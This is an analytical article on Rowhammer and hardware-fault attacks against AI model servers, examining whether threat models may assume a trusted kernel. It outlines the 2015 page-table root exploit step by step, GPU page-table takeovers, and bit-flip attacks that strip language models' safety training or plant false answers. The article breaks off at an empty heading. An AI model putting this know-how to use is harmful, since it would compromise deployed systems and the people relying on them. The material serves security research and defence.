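# Can the Operating System Be Trusted When Hardware Faults Are Used to Attack AI Models?

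## Memory faults, page tables and the kernel on a model server

A deployed AI model's answers depend on its weights, a large set of numbers stored in a computer's memory. An attacker can change these weights without permission to write to that memory, by provoking hardware faults that flip single bits from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Flipping the right bits can wreck a model while it runs. *DeepHammer* (Yao, Rakin and Fan, 2020) demonstrated this on twelve neural network designs. Flipping between 2 and 24 bits was enough to reduce a network to random guessing, even in networks with millions of weights. An attack on a model's stored parameters is a weight attack.

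Research on weight attacks starts from a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do, what the attacker wants, and which parts of the system are trusted. Many of these threat models treat the kernel, the core of the operating system, as trusted. The kernel has full control of the machine and uses page tables to keep programs out of each other's memory. Those tables are stored in memory chips, as the weights are, so an attacker who can flip bits in the weights might also be able to flip bits in the tables.

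### How hammering flips bits

DRAM, the main memory of almost every computer, stores each bit as electric charge in a cell with a tiny capacitor and a transistor. The cells form a grid of rows and columns, and a chip has several such grids, called banks. To read even one byte, the memory controller has to activate a whole row. It does this through the wordline, a wire along the row that turns on the transistor in every cell. The charge flows out, and a row buffer captures the values and restores them to the cells. The controller has to close this row before it can activate another in the same bank.

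Capacitors leak charge, so the memory must also refresh every row regularly. Ordinary computer memory usually does this every 64 milliseconds, as Seaborn and Dullien (2015) explain in a post for Project Zero, Google's security research team. GDDR6, the graphics memory on many GPU cards, does it every 32 milliseconds.

In a Rowhammer attack, a program activates a row of memory many thousands of times between two refreshes. Each activation slightly disturbs the cells in the adjacent rows. One activation does no harm, but together they can change a cell's charge enough that it reads incorrectly. The row that the attacker activates is called the aggressor, and the row that loses data is called the victim. The attacker never reads or writes the victim row, and may not have permission to.

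*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) traces the flips to electrons that move in the silicon around neighbouring cells. In some places, an aggressor cell and a victim cell share a strip of silicon. Defects near the wordline trap electrons while the aggressor row is open and release them when it closes. Some of these electrons drift into the victim's capacitor, and after enough repetitions a 1 turns into a 0. In other places, the aggressor's wordline only passes by the victim cell. Its electric field pulls electrons out of the cell, not all of them return, and a 0 can turn into a 1. In the usual layout, half the cells in a victim row share silicon with cells in a given aggressor row, and the aggressor's wordline only passes by the other half, so hammering one row can cause flips in both directions.

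An attacker can hammer one neighbour of the victim row (single-sided hammering) or alternate between the neighbours on both sides (double-sided hammering). The double-sided method is quicker because, as one neighbour's wordline opens, it pulls electrons just released by the other towards the victim. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues found that the weakest cells on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, flipped after about 13,000 activations with single-sided hammering and about 8,500 with double-sided. A bank on this card can open a new row roughly every 47 nanoseconds, which allows about 680,000 activations per 32-millisecond refresh window, far more than either method needed.

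The physics is not quite settled. Earlier device models predicted that double-sided hammering would suppress flips from 0 to 1, but real chips show flips in both directions. Simulation and experiment agreed only after the 2026 study changed how the models treat distances and charge traps. The scale of the problem has been clear since 2014, when Yoongu Kim, Onur Mutlu and colleagues published the first systematic study. They tested 129 memory modules from three manufacturers and found flips in 110, according to *RowHammer* (2019), a retrospective from the same group. Mutlu (2023), in *Retrospective*, stresses that a simple program without special rights could cause the flips on real machines. As cells have shrunk, the number of activations needed to cause a flip has fallen from around 139,000 in older DDR3 memory to 10,000 in DDR4 and 4,800 in the low-power memory of mobile devices.

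Flips also tend to recur in the same cells, as Seaborn and Dullien observed. An attacker can therefore hammer their own memory, note which cells flip, release those pages, and get the system to store valuable data there. Steering the memory allocator in this way is called memory massaging. A weak cell can flip whatever data it holds, and one that holds part of a model weight can later hold part of a kernel table. Manufacturers have added defences, chiefly Target Row Refresh (TRR), which refreshes the neighbours of frequently activated rows, and error-correcting code (ECC), which repairs single flipped bits. Attackers have beaten both, including on NVIDIA workstation cards, according to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*.

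### How page tables keep programs apart

Each program has its own virtual address space, and hardware called the memory management unit (MMU) translates every virtual address into a physical one. The MMU translates addresses page by page, with pages typically 4 KB in size, using a data structure called the page table that records which physical page each virtual page maps to. Ordinary programs are isolated from one another because a program has no address for another program's memory unless an entry in its own page table maps to that memory.

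A single flat table for a whole address space would be enormous, so the page table is a tree. On a common x86-64 machine a virtual address has 48 bits in use: four groups of nine, followed by twelve. Each table in the tree fills one 4 KB page and has 512 entries of eight bytes, and nine bits are just enough to choose among 512. The translation, or page-table walk, goes as follows:

1. A processor register holds the physical address of the running program's top-level table. The first nine bits of the virtual address select an entry in it.
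2. That entry gives the physical page of a table one level down, where the next nine bits select an entry, and so on through the third level.
3. The entry at the fourth level is the page-table entry (PTE), which gives the physical page that holds the data.
4. The last twelve bits select one of the 4,096 bytes in that page.

In Linux, these levels run from the Page Global Directory at the top to the PTE at the bottom, with an extra level on machines that need it, according to *Page Tables* in the Linux kernel documentation. The processor keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer, and walks the tree only when it finds no match there. The tables at every level occupy ordinary physical pages, according to InformIT's textbook chapter *Page Table Management*. They are therefore stored in DRAM rows that have neighbouring rows, and much of the later argument depends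 on this.

A PTE contains a page-frame number (PFN) and flags. The PFN identifies the physical page and, on x86-64, takes up bits 12 to 51. Some flags specify whether the page is present in memory, whether the program may write to it, and whether only the kernel may use it. Another, the dirty bit, records that something has written to the page. The MMU uses whatever values the entry contains, and an ordinary PTE carries no signature to prove that the kernel wrote it.

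The effect of a bit flip depends on its position in the entry. A flip in a permission flag could make a read-only page writable. A flip in the PFN sends the program to a different physical page. Because the PFN starts at bit 12 and a page has 2^12 bytes, flipping bit *k* of the entry moves the destination by 2^*k* bytes. Flipping bit 12 leads to an adjacent page, and flipping bit 30 leads to one a gigabyte away. Flipping bit 51 usually leads past the end of the installed memory, which makes it useless to an attacker.

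A corrupted PTE is most valuable to an attacker when it points to another page table. Seaborn and Dullien used one well-placed bit flip to make a PTE in their unprivileged program point to one of that program's own page tables. The program could then write its own PTEs and so access all of physical memory. They used this access to obtain root, the highest level of user rights on Linux. Gaining rights that the system did not grant is called privilege escalation.

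Weights tolerate bit flips far better than page tables do. Yao and colleagues found that a single flip in a network with 8-bit weights had no visible effect on accuracy 99 percent of the time, and that even 100 random flips in one such network lowered its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Most flips in page tables are also useless to an attacker, who has the added problem of getting a table onto the weak memory cell. But a successful flip in a page table gives the attacker far more than a flip in a weight.

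### What the kernel, the hypervisor and the GPU driver each enforce

The host kernel writes the page tables of every program on the machine and is responsible for keeping those programs apart. On a cloud server, a hypervisor often runs beneath it and hosts several guest operating systems, each in its own virtual machine. The hypervisor maintains a second set of page tables, which translate the addresses a guest kernel treats as physical into real ones, so a guest should stay within its own share of memory even if its kernel is compromised.

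A GPU has its own memory, and *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it is managed on NVIDIA cards. User code on the GPU has the lowest privilege. The GPU driver, which runs in kernel mode on the host, allocates GPU memory, builds a separate GPU page table for each process and sets up the mappings. An MMU on the card enforces those mappings at every access. Although the driver has kernel privileges, the page tables it writes are stored on the card, in the same memory as user data.

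GPU page-table entries resemble those of the processor, with a 46-bit PFN and flags for read-only and privileged pages. They also have a two-bit aperture field, absent from ordinary PTEs, that determines whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host's. A GPU can legitimately read and write host memory to exchange data with the processor. The host uses hardware called an IOMMU to restrict which parts of its memory a device can reach.

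### One request through the server

On a server with one GPU that runs a chat model, the server program reads the weights from disk into host DRAM at startup and copies them to the GPU's memory. Code is also copied to the GPU, including routines from libraries such as cuBLAS, which NVIDIA supplies for multiplying matrices. The driver builds the GPU page tables that the program uses to access the weights and code.

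A user's prompt then arrives over the network. The host kernel places it in host DRAM, where the server program reads it through the host page tables and turns it into a list of numbers. The program calls the driver to copy these numbers to the GPU and start the computation. The GPU's cores fetch the library code, read the weights and multiply, layer by layer, while the card's MMU translates each address using the GPU page tables. The result returns to host DRAM, and the server program turns it into text and sends it to the user.

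A single answer thus depends on two sets of page tables in two different memories:

| What | Where it lies | What controls access to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, when the model runs on the processor | Host DRAM | Host kernel |
| Weights, when the model runs on a GPU | GDDR or HBM on the card | GPU driver |
| GPU code, such as matrix routines | GDDR or HBM on the card | GPU driver |
| Host page tables | Host DRAM | Host kernel |
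| Hypervisor's page tables | Host DRAM | Hypervisor |
| GPU page tables | GDDR or HBM on the card | GPU driver |
| GPU driver's own data | Host DRAM | Host kernel |

Workstation and gaming cards usually use GDDR memory, while data-centre accelerators usually use HBM, in which memory chips are stacked next to the processor.

Yao and colleagues worked in the setting described in the first row of the table. Their victim's weights were in host DRAM in 4 KB pages, the same size as an x86-64 page table. Each page holds 4,096 eight-bit weights or 512 PTEs. On a GPU server, the weights share memory with GPU page tables, while the host's page tables are on the other side of the connection between the GPU and the host. Despite this separation, Lin and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both corrupted GPU page tables in 2026 and from there took control of the host.

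### The trusted-kernel assumption

The trusted-kernel assumption is that an attacker who can flip bits in a model's memory cannot corrupt the operating system kernel or its page tables.

In the threat model of *DeepHammer*, Yao and colleagues assume that the operating system and hypervisor are benign and up to date, and separately that kernel protections guard structures such as page tables. The first assumption means that the kernel's code has no bugs this attacker can exploit. The second means that the attacker cannot flip bits in the kernel's data.

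Evidence that a kernel is fully patched doesn't show that its page tables are safe from bit flips, because the tables stay in the same DRAM after every patch. Whether an attacker can flip bits in them depends on which rows the attacker can activate, what is stored in the neighboring rows, and whether the hardware catches the error in time.

Seaborn and Dullien's other exploit targeted Native Client, a Google system that checked a program's machine code before running it in a sandbox. The check relied on memory staying the same unless something wrote to it, so the attack didn't need a bug in the checker. The attackers used hammering to change instructions that had already passed the check, turning a safe jump into an unsafe one, and their program escaped the sandbox. About 13 percent of the possible bit flips in the instruction sequence they targeted were usable.

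The phrase "its page tables" is also somewhat vague. For a model that runs on the CPU, it clearly means the host's page tables. On a GPU server, the driver is also kernel software, so the phrase could equally refer to the page tables on the card, though a threat model written with host memory in mind may leave them out.

### What access each kind of fault requires

Rowhammer is one of several ways to cause a fault on purpose. How much the assumption of a trusted operating system matters depends on what the attacker needed to begin the attack.

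Some attacks require physical access to the machine. In voltage glitching, the attacker briefly disturbs a chip's power supply so that it computes a wrong value or skips a security check. In a laser attack, the attacker grinds away part of the chip's package and fires short pulses at the back of the silicon. *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching* (Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues, 2021) studied an NVIDIA Tegra X2, a chip for embedded devices. Attackers can often get physical access to such devices, so their makers have reason to include tampering in the threat model.

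In 2026 a researcher known as Kate disturbed the power supply of NVIDIA's GA100, the chip inside the A100 data-centre accelerator, during start-up until she could write to fuses that NVIDIA had locked, according to TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX*. She used a board built around an $8 microcontroller, and nine of her ten cards, which had been sold for cryptocurrency mining with most of their memory disabled, ended up with 80 GB of working memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU*.

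The assumption that the kernel is intact is weak when an attacker can physically tamper with the hardware. A glitch during start-up can defeat a security check before the kernel has loaded. A study of physical attacks may target only the weights, but that choice doesn't show that the kernel was out of reach.

Software can also cause faults by setting a processor's voltage or clock speed outside its reliable range. Normally only the kernel or an administrator can change these settings, so the attacker usually has kernel rights already, and an analysis of these attacks can't assume that the kernel is trustworthy. The attacks make sense mainly against targets designed to withstand a hostile kernel, as in confidential computing, where hardware isolates a workload even from the host's operating system.

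Rowhammer requires neither physical access nor administrator privileges. The attacker in *DeepHammer* runs an ordinary process on the same machine as the model and can map the weight file as read-only. Hu and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who can run unprivileged code on the processor and the GPU but has no physical access. Such an attacker starts with no control over the kernel, so the trusted-kernel assumption is at least consistent with the rest of the threat model. But it also requires that something on the machine either keeps the rows this attacker can hammer away from the page tables or stops the bit flips from taking effect.

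## The case for assuming an intact kernel

In *DeepHammer*, Yao and colleagues assume that an unprivileged attacker faces an up-to-date operating system and hypervisor. They also assume kernel protections that guard page tables "against full system exploitation", which should keep bit flips out of those tables. As an example, they cite CATT, a defence that Ferdinand Brasser and colleagues published in 2017.

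CATT changes how the kernel allocates memory, leaving a gap in physical memory between the kernel's pages and those of user programs, as Gruss, Lipp and colleagues (2017) explain in *Another Flip in the Wall of Rowhammer Defenses*. An attacker's rows then border only on the gap or on other user memory. A model's weights are user memory, so if CATT works, an attacker can flip bits in the weights but not in the page tables, which is the situation Yao and colleagues assume.

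They also write that three earlier Rowhammer papers make similar assumptions, but those papers support the claim unevenly. Gruss and colleagues assumed a fully patched system with CATT-style isolation, but their aim was to defeat it. They became root by flipping bits in sudo, a user program that runs with root's rights, and left the page tables unchanged. Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) studied weight attacks in *Terminal Brain Damage* and didn't mention the kernel in their threat model. The third paper, RAMBleed, by Andrew Kwong and colleagues, uses Rowhammer to read secrets from memory instead of changing them.

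### What weight attacks achieve without touching the kernel

*DeepHammer* targeted models that are difficult to attack because they store each weight as an 8-bit integer. Such an integer has only 256 possible values, so flipping even the top bit moves a weight by just 128 steps. A single flip therefore rarely matters, and the attacker has to find a combination that does.

The attacker knows the model's weights, so the search can run on a separate copy. The attacker feeds the copy a batch of test data and computes gradients, which measure how strongly the model's error depends on each bit, to shortlist bits from every layer. The attacker tries each candidate, picks the most damaging one that the machine's weak memory cells can actually flip, and repeats the search with that flip in place, building a chain of bits. The attacker then uses memory massaging to place the right pages of weights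 on the right cells, and hammers the memory to flip those bits. Precision matters because Yao and colleagues found that extra, unplanned flips reduced the damage.

The twelve test cases used four datasets: one of clothing pictures, two of object photographs, and one of spoken commands. MobileNet-V2, a compact image classifier, needed only 2 bit flips to fall from 72 percent accuracy to 0.19 percent on ImageNet, where random guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1 percent. ResNet-18 needed 24 flips. VGG-16 fell from 93 percent to 11 percent on a ten-class dataset after 13 flips, which took 66 seconds of hammering. After preparation, every attack finished within ten minutes.

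The test machine was easy to attack. It had older DDR3 memory, in which the team found about 600,000 weak cells. When they used only one in a thousand of those cells, the attack still succeeded on two of the four networks they tried.

Many models store their weights as floating-point numbers instead, and there a single flip can be enough. The 16-bit format FP16 has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If the exponent bits spell the number *e*, a normal value equals ±1.*fraction* × 2^(*e* − 15). Coalson, Woo and colleagues (2024), in *PrisonBreak*, give the example of a weight of about −0.1094, or −1.75 × 2^−4, for which *e* is 11:

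| | Sign | Exponent | Fraction | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weight | 1 | 01011 | 1100000000 | −0.109375 |
| One fraction bit flipped | 1 | 01011 | 1110000000 | −0.1171875 |
| Top exponent bit flipped | 1 | 11011 | 1100000000 | −7,168 |

The top exponent bit is worth 16. For a normal weight below 1 in magnitude, *e* is between 1 and 14, so this bit is always 0. Setting it to 1 adds 16 to *e* and multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. The new *e* is at most 30, so the result is still an ordinary number, since only 31 is reserved for infinity and invalid results. The network therefore keeps computing, but the changed weight can outweigh all the others in any sum that includes it. In the 32-bit format, the same flip multiplies a weight by 2^128.

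*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) showed that this works on a real GPU. The researchers hammered four memory banks of an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with error correction switched off and found eight bit flips. They tried four of these flips on five image classifiers with FP16 weights, on a card that the attacker and the victim took turns using. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit, and one of these cut the ResNet50 classifier's accuracy from 80.26 percent to 0.08 percent. The other two flips hit fraction bits and changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

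These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, each with a different weight on the weak cell. With one of the exponent flips, eight attempts were enough to make the models lose more than 99 percent of their accuracy on average. The team found no flips on two other NVIDIA cards, an A100 with HBM memory and an RTX 3080.

Both the hammering and the attacks have improved since. According to *GPUThor* (2026), *GDDRHammer* produced 34 times as many bit flips by hammering from both sides. *SBFA* (2025) describes a way to break a large language model with one bit flip, even when its weights are integers.

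### Separating the model from the machine

One reason to assume an intact kernel is to find out how fragile the model itself is. Hong and colleagues give the clearest account of this. They simulated an attacker who cannot choose where bit flips land, and confined the flips to the code and data in the victim's process. They explain that an attack on arbitrary system memory is "inherently environment-specific". They had first planned to run everything on physical machines, but decided that results from their own memory modules would be hard to generalise, so they used a published database of flips from 12 memory setups instead.

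This let them measure properties of the networks. They tested 19 image classifiers and found that in most of them roughly half the parameters were vulnerable, meaning that one well-chosen bit flip in such a parameter would make the model lose more than a tenth of its accuracy. All 19 had at least one parameter where a single flip removed over 90 percent. In the simulated blind attack on VGG-16, the attacker seriously damaged the model in about 16 of 25 runs on the average memory setup. The process crashed in only 6 of 300 runs, because the weights take up most of its memory and most flips in them have no effect.

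These numbers would be the same on a machine with a compromised kernel. For questions about the model, such as which layers or number formats are most fragile, assuming an intact kernel does no harm and removes a lot of noise. The assumption becomes a problem when someone uses the same numbers to estimate the risk to a particular server, because the worst damage may happen in the part of memory it excludes.

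### Small page tables and large models

The assumption also rests on page table entries taking up much less memory than the model they map, which makes them easier to protect. At 8 bytes per 4 KB page, they take up 1/512 as much. A language model with 8 billion 16-bit weights fills 16 GB, and its entries fill about 32 MB. *GPUBreach* reports that the driver on NVIDIA GPUs normally uses 2 MB pages with 16-byte entries. At those sizes, the entries for the same model fill about 128 KB. A system could surround that little memory with empty rows or store it in specially protected memory, but doing the same for 16 GB of weights would be expensive.

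Protecting only the most important weights doesn't stop the attack. Yao and colleagues repeatedly found the most damaging bits in VGG-16, treated them as protected, and searched again among the rest. After ten rounds the attack was still about as effective as before, because too many other damaging bits remained.

Models with integer weights usually keep a few small groups of numbers, such as the biases that a layer adds to its outputs, in a more precise format. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that bit flips in these groups do far more damage than flips in the integer weights. In six image and speech networks, the mean squared change in the model's raw outputs was between 65 and 12,000 times larger for a typical bias group than for a typical group of 8-bit weights. In the paper's attack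 on a real machine, the median run reduced four language models to chance accuracy on a multiple-choice test.

A defender could protect these small groups with little overhead, as with page tables. But *DeepHammer* got its results by flipping ordinary 8-bit weights, so most of the model would still need protection.

The size argument is a good reason to think that page tables can be protected, but not that a given server protects them. An attacker needs only one useful bit flip in a page table, and a small target is no safer than a large one if the attacker can get it placed on a weak memory cell.

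### Why an attacker with root wouldn't bother

Gruss and colleagues note that an attacker who controls a page table effectively has kernel privileges. Such an attacker can read the weights, overwrite any number of them or replace the whole model, regardless of which memory cells are weak.

An attacker with root could load a modified copy of the model in minutes, whereas a weight attack requires a long search for suitable bits. Coalson and colleagues estimate that an unoptimised search for 25 such bits in a language model with 7 billion parameters would take about 177 days on one NVIDIA A40 card. They reduced this to about nine days.

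Research on weight attacks makes most sense for an attacker who can't get root, which is the attacker the trusted-kernel assumption describes. This is a sound reason to make the assumption in a threat model, but it is weak evidence that the kernel is safe. The argument can even count against the assumption. If the same hammering could give root access, a sensible attacker would go for that instead, and the weight attack would be a poor guide to what happens on that machine.

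### Whether weight attacks are quieter

A weight attack might still be attractive if it is harder to notice than a takeover of the host. Coalson and colleagues removed the safety training of ten open language models with 5 to 25 bit flips each, and their attacks succeeded on 80 to 98 percent of harmful requests. Coalson and colleagues say the attack is less detectable because the models stayed almost as good at ordinary tasks.

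In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) targeted individual answers. They used fewer than 50 bit flips to limit side effects, and in their example a model names William Henry Harrison as the first president of the United States but answers other questions correctly. Flipped bits also generally disappear when the machine restarts, so a restart may remove both the damage and the evidence.

Corrupting a page table is riskier, at least at the start. Lin and colleagues write in *GPUBreach* that the first corrupted entry is likely to point to an invalid page or to another user's data, so the attacker has to repeat the process until an entry points somewhere useful. Each failure could cause an error that someone notices.

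Once the attacker has control, however, the advantage in stealth largely disappears. The same team used its access to change a single branch instruction in the cuBLAS matrix library in GPU memory. This reduced the accuracy of models from up to 80 percent to 0, and the team calls it stealthier than tampering with weights. Defences that check only the weights would miss it. An attacker with root could also make the same few subtle weight changes that Coalson and colleagues or Guo and colleagues made, without hammering the model. Stealth is therefore a reason to prefer small changes to a model over large ones, but only a modest reason to prefer a weight attack to root.

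### How published threat models treat the kernel

Few later authors spell out the assumption as fully as Yao and colleagues did, and some give it only a sentence. *JITterFlip* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attacked the host code that selects compiled parts of a language model and sends work to the GPU. Flipping one bit in this code could turn the output into gibberish. In other cases, the answers stayed the same but each request took about 100 times longer.

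Other papers leave the kernel out. *Invisible Hands* (Almalky, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looks for sensitive weights using only a model's public architecture. Its threat model covers what the attacker knows and leaves the bit flipping to "conventional side-channel mechanisms".

| Work | What the attacker corrupts | Wording on the kernel | Trusted-kernel assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues (2019) | Weights and code of one process, in simulation | None | Silent |
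| Yao and colleagues (2020) | Weights in host memory | Up-to-date system, with page tables guarded | Stated in full |
| Coalson and colleagues (2024) | Weights in GPU memory | "The host OS is uncompromised" | Stated briefly |
| Lin and colleagues, *GPUHammer* (2025) | Weights in GPU memory | None | Silent |
| Almalky and colleagues (2025) | Language-model weights | None | Silent |
| Guo and colleagues (2026) | Language-model weights in main memory | Only that the attacker has "access to the same machine" | Silent |
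| Lin and colleagues, *GPUBreach* (2026) | GPU page tables | Corrupting page tables is the attacker's goal | Dropped |
| Wang and colleagues (2026) | Serving code in host memory | System "assumed to be correct" and to enforce isolation | Stated briefly |
| Abumandour and colleagues (2026) | Biases and similar values in host memory | Platform "is uncompromised and runs up-to-date software" | Stated briefly |

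Only Yao and colleagues both mention page tables and name a defence for them. The shorter versions of the assumption are weaker than they look. "Uncompromised" describes the host only when the attack begins, and the attacker's own bit flips could still compromise it a minute later.

Wang and colleagues assume that the system enforces memory protection, and conclude that the attacker cannot read or write the victim's memory. Their attack changes a bit in that memory without reading or writing it. The target is in host DRAM, which also holds the host's page tables, so their attack depends on the assumption more than an attack confined to the GPU does.

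Not discussing the kernel is a bigger omission in some papers than in others. Wang and colleagues point out that some bit-flip studies only emulate the flips and never attack real hardware. Such a study can show which weights are sensitive without assuming anything about the kernel. *GPUHammer* demonstrated an attack on real hardware and named GPU page tables as a possible future target.

Chris Lin, Joyce Qu and Gururaj Saileshwar, who wrote *GPUHammer*, also co-wrote *PrisonBreak* and *GPUBreach*. A revised version of *PrisonBreak* demonstrates its attack on an A6000 with error correction off and assumes that the host operating system is uncompromised. *GPUBreach* uses the same model of card, also with error correction off, but its attack ends with a root shell on the host. The researchers used much the same hardware in both papers to study different questions.

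## The case against the assumption, and the case for making it conditional

The case against the trusted-kernel assumption starts from what a weight attack already requires:

1. Weights and page tables share physical memory, in host DRAM or on the GPU card.
2. Software permissions don't stop the fault, because a hammering program accesses only its own rows.
3. The attacker chooses what to corrupt, by using memory massaging to place data on weak cells.
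4. A threat model that allows precise flips in weights therefore has to explain why the same attacker can't flip bits in page tables.

Some papers on weight attacks contain evidence for this argument. *ZeBRA* (2021), which presents a way to ruin image classifiers without real test data, cites Google's 2015 takeover of a kernel to show that flipping bits in weights is feasible. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) describes page tables, cryptographic keys and model weights as targets of the same fault.

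*RADAR* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2021) proposes a defence that detects changed weights. It assumes that the attacker can't corrupt the kernel and gives an explicit reason: "otherwise the attacker would be able to break the system". This explains why the study needs the assumption, but doesn't show whether the assumption holds on a real machine.

The opposing argument is weakest on the attacker's choice of target. An attacker can often predict where the pages of a model file will go, but the kernel decides where to put its page tables, and an unprivileged program can't read them to check. Page tables are a possible target because they share memory with the weights, but attacking them is practical only if the attacker can get a table onto a weak cell. Seaborn and Dullien solved that problem in 2015, five years before *DeepHammer*.

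### The 2015 exploit

In their 2014 study of Rowhammer, Yoongu Kim and colleagues wrote that they believed someone could develop it into a takeover of the whole system, but they left that for future work. Seaborn and Dullien took up that work. Their slides, *Exploiting the DRAM rowhammer bug to gain kernel privileges*, trace the general strategy to a 2003 paper by Sudhakar Govindavajhala and Andrew Appel, who used random memory errors to escape from a Java virtual machine. The attacker finds a kind of data that gives extra rights if one of its bits changes, fills as much memory as possible with it, and waits for an error. Page tables suit this strategy well because they are dense, the processor trusts them, and they control access to everything else.

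The exploit ran as an ordinary Linux program:

1. The program hammered its own memory to find weak cells. It kept only a cell whose position within a 64-bit word would fall in a useful part of a PTE.
2. It then mapped the same file into its address space thousands of times. The file's data took up no extra memory, but the mappings needed new page tables. Filling 3 GB with page tables took about three seconds.
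3. Partway through, the program gave the page with the weak cell back to the kernel, which was then likely to use it for a page table.
4. The program hammered the neighbouring rows again. It couldn't see the table, so it looked through its mappings for one that no longer led to the file.
5. If that mapping now led to one of the program's own page tables, the program could edit the table and reach any page in physical memory.
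6. It used this access to overwrite the start of a system utility that runs with root's rights, and then ran the utility.

Two of these steps were harder than they sound. One of the researchers spent several afternoons trying to make Linux reuse an ordinary page for a page table. Seaborn solved this by using up so much memory that the kernel had little else to choose from. The second difficulty was that a small change in a PFN makes it point to a nearby page. If the file's pages were next to each other, the corrupted entry would probably point to another page of the same file, which the program could already write to, so the researchers first scattered the file across physical memory.

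They tested 29 laptops, all with DDR3 memory and no ECC, and saw bit flips on 15. The desktops they tried showed none, possibly because ECC hid the errors. They warned that the sample was too small to be representative. They also ran the exploit on a machine with plenty of free memory, and said that it might need more work on a heavily loaded one. A busy model server could well be heavily loaded, since the weights may take up much of the memory that the attacker wants to fill with page tables.

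The exploit shows that an unprivileged program can get a page table onto a weak cell without knowing where the kernel keeps its tables. It doesn't show that page tables can be attacked this way on every server, but it is enough to make excluding page-table attacks without explanation hard to defend.

### How likely is a flip to be useful?

A machine with 16 GB of memory has 2^34 bytes, or 2^22 pages of 4 KB each. It therefore takes 22 bits of the PFN to select a page within memory. A PTE has 64 bits, so if a flip is equally likely to hit any of them, the chance that it redirects the entry to another existing page is

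22 / 64 ≈ 34 percent.

Seaborn and Dullien give the same calculation for a 4 GB machine, where 20 bits matter and the chance is 31 percent. The chance that a flip hits the single bit that makes a page writable is only 1/64, about 2 percent.

The redirected entry must also point to a page table. If the attacker's page tables fill a share *f* of memory and the destination is effectively random, the chance that it does is about *f*. The chance that one random flip in a PTE gives the attacker a page table is then about 0.34 × *f*.

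If programs map all 16 GB once, in 4 KB pages, the page-table entries take up about 1/512 of memory and the combined chance is about 0.07 percent. An attacker who fills half of memory with page tables raises it to 17 percent.

Those odds are for a blind flip, but weak cells are repeatable, so a Rowhammer attacker can discard the unsuitable ones before starting. The 34 percent is then the share of weak cells worth using. With ten weak cells in random positions, the chance that at least one is suitable is 1 − (42/64)^10, or more than 98 percent. Once the attacker has a suitable cell, each attempt succeeds with a probability of roughly *f*, or about half that if the cell flips in only one direction, since the bit must start with the right value. The attacker can also try again after a failure. The proportion of useful flips was similar on a real GPU, where Lin and colleagues could use 9 of the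 34 flips they found, or 26 percent.

A quantized model, which stores most of its weights as small integers, usually takes more flips to ruin, and they have to be more exact:

| Target | Which bits matter | Flips | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page table on a 16 GB machine | Any of 22 bits in a PTE in use | 1 | Access to all physical memory, if the entry lands on a page table |
| 8-bit weights of ResNet-18, chosen bits (Li and colleagues) | Usually the top bit of particular weights | 10 | Accuracy falls from about 70 percent to 0.18 percent |
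| 8-bit weights, random bits (Li and colleagues) | Any | 100 | Accuracy falls by less than 1 percent |
| Biases and similar high-precision values (Abumandour and colleagues) | Any | Median of 24 or fewer in successful runs | Accuracy falls to chance |

In the *RADAR* experiments, the search for damaging bits chose 1,000 flips in each of two networks. In one network all 1,000 were in the top bit of a weight, and in the other 913 were. Yao and colleagues also ran into the problem that several of the best bits may be in the same 4 KB page of weights, and the machine may have no physical page with weak cells in all of those positions.

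An example from Abumandour and colleagues quantifies the difference in precision. They consider a very robust memory module, with one weak cell per 100 million bits, and an attacker who has searched 1 GiB of it and found about 86 weak cells. A 4 KB page has 32,768 bits, so the chance that any of those cells matches one specified bit of a page is about 86/32,768, or 0.26 percent. By the same method, about 30 of the 86 cells would be in a useful position for a PTE on the 16 GB machine. Both figures ignore the direction in which each cell flips.

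This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty of weight attacks, because the attacker rarely needs to flip one particular bit. Yao and colleagues searched only among bits that the machine's weak cells could flip. Abumandour and colleagues accepted a flip anywhere in a model's biases and similar values, which raised the chance of getting at least one flip from 0.26 percent to between 95 and 100 percent on the six image and speech networks they studied. Precision is therefore no longer much of an obstacle to attacking models that have such values.

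The odds still don't justify dismissing page-table flips as too difficult. A researcher who assumes an attacker can make ten exact flips in a model has assumed more precision than the 2015 exploit needed. The placement of the page table could still stop the attacker, but that depends on the kernel and the hardware.

### Would an attacker with root still attack the model?

An attacker with root doesn't need to hammer the weights but may still want to corrupt the model's answers, and controlling the page tables is a good way to do that.

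An attacker who controls the GPU's page tables can also copy the model's weights, which most weight attacks need for their search. Lin and colleagues used this control to read the weights of a language model running on a server.

The attacker can also make changes that would be very hard to achieve by hammering. In their attack on NVIDIA's matrix library, Lin and colleagues had to find one useful branch instruction among 5,436. Tampering with branches at random failed 1,000 times over 24 hours. They then used one image classifier to search more systematically, disabling large blocks of code and narrowing down which ones mattered, and found the branch in less than two hours. The same change worked on all five classifiers they tested and altered their running time by less than 7 percent. An attacker limited to weak cells could change that instruction only if a suitable cell happened to be available.

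This attack might not go unnoticed. The change is hard to trace because users can't normally inspect code in GPU memory, but people would soon notice a classifier that gets almost everything wrong. Going on to take over the host would be even easier to detect. Lin and colleagues' exploit corrupted the GPU's message queue, and the card needed a reset before it would work again, which would interrupt any model running on it. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would do better to stop once they controlled the GPU's memory.

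Even so, taking over the operating system can be a step in an attack on a model. A security assessment of a real server therefore can't leave out page tables on the grounds that root access makes a weight attack pointless.

### The conditional view

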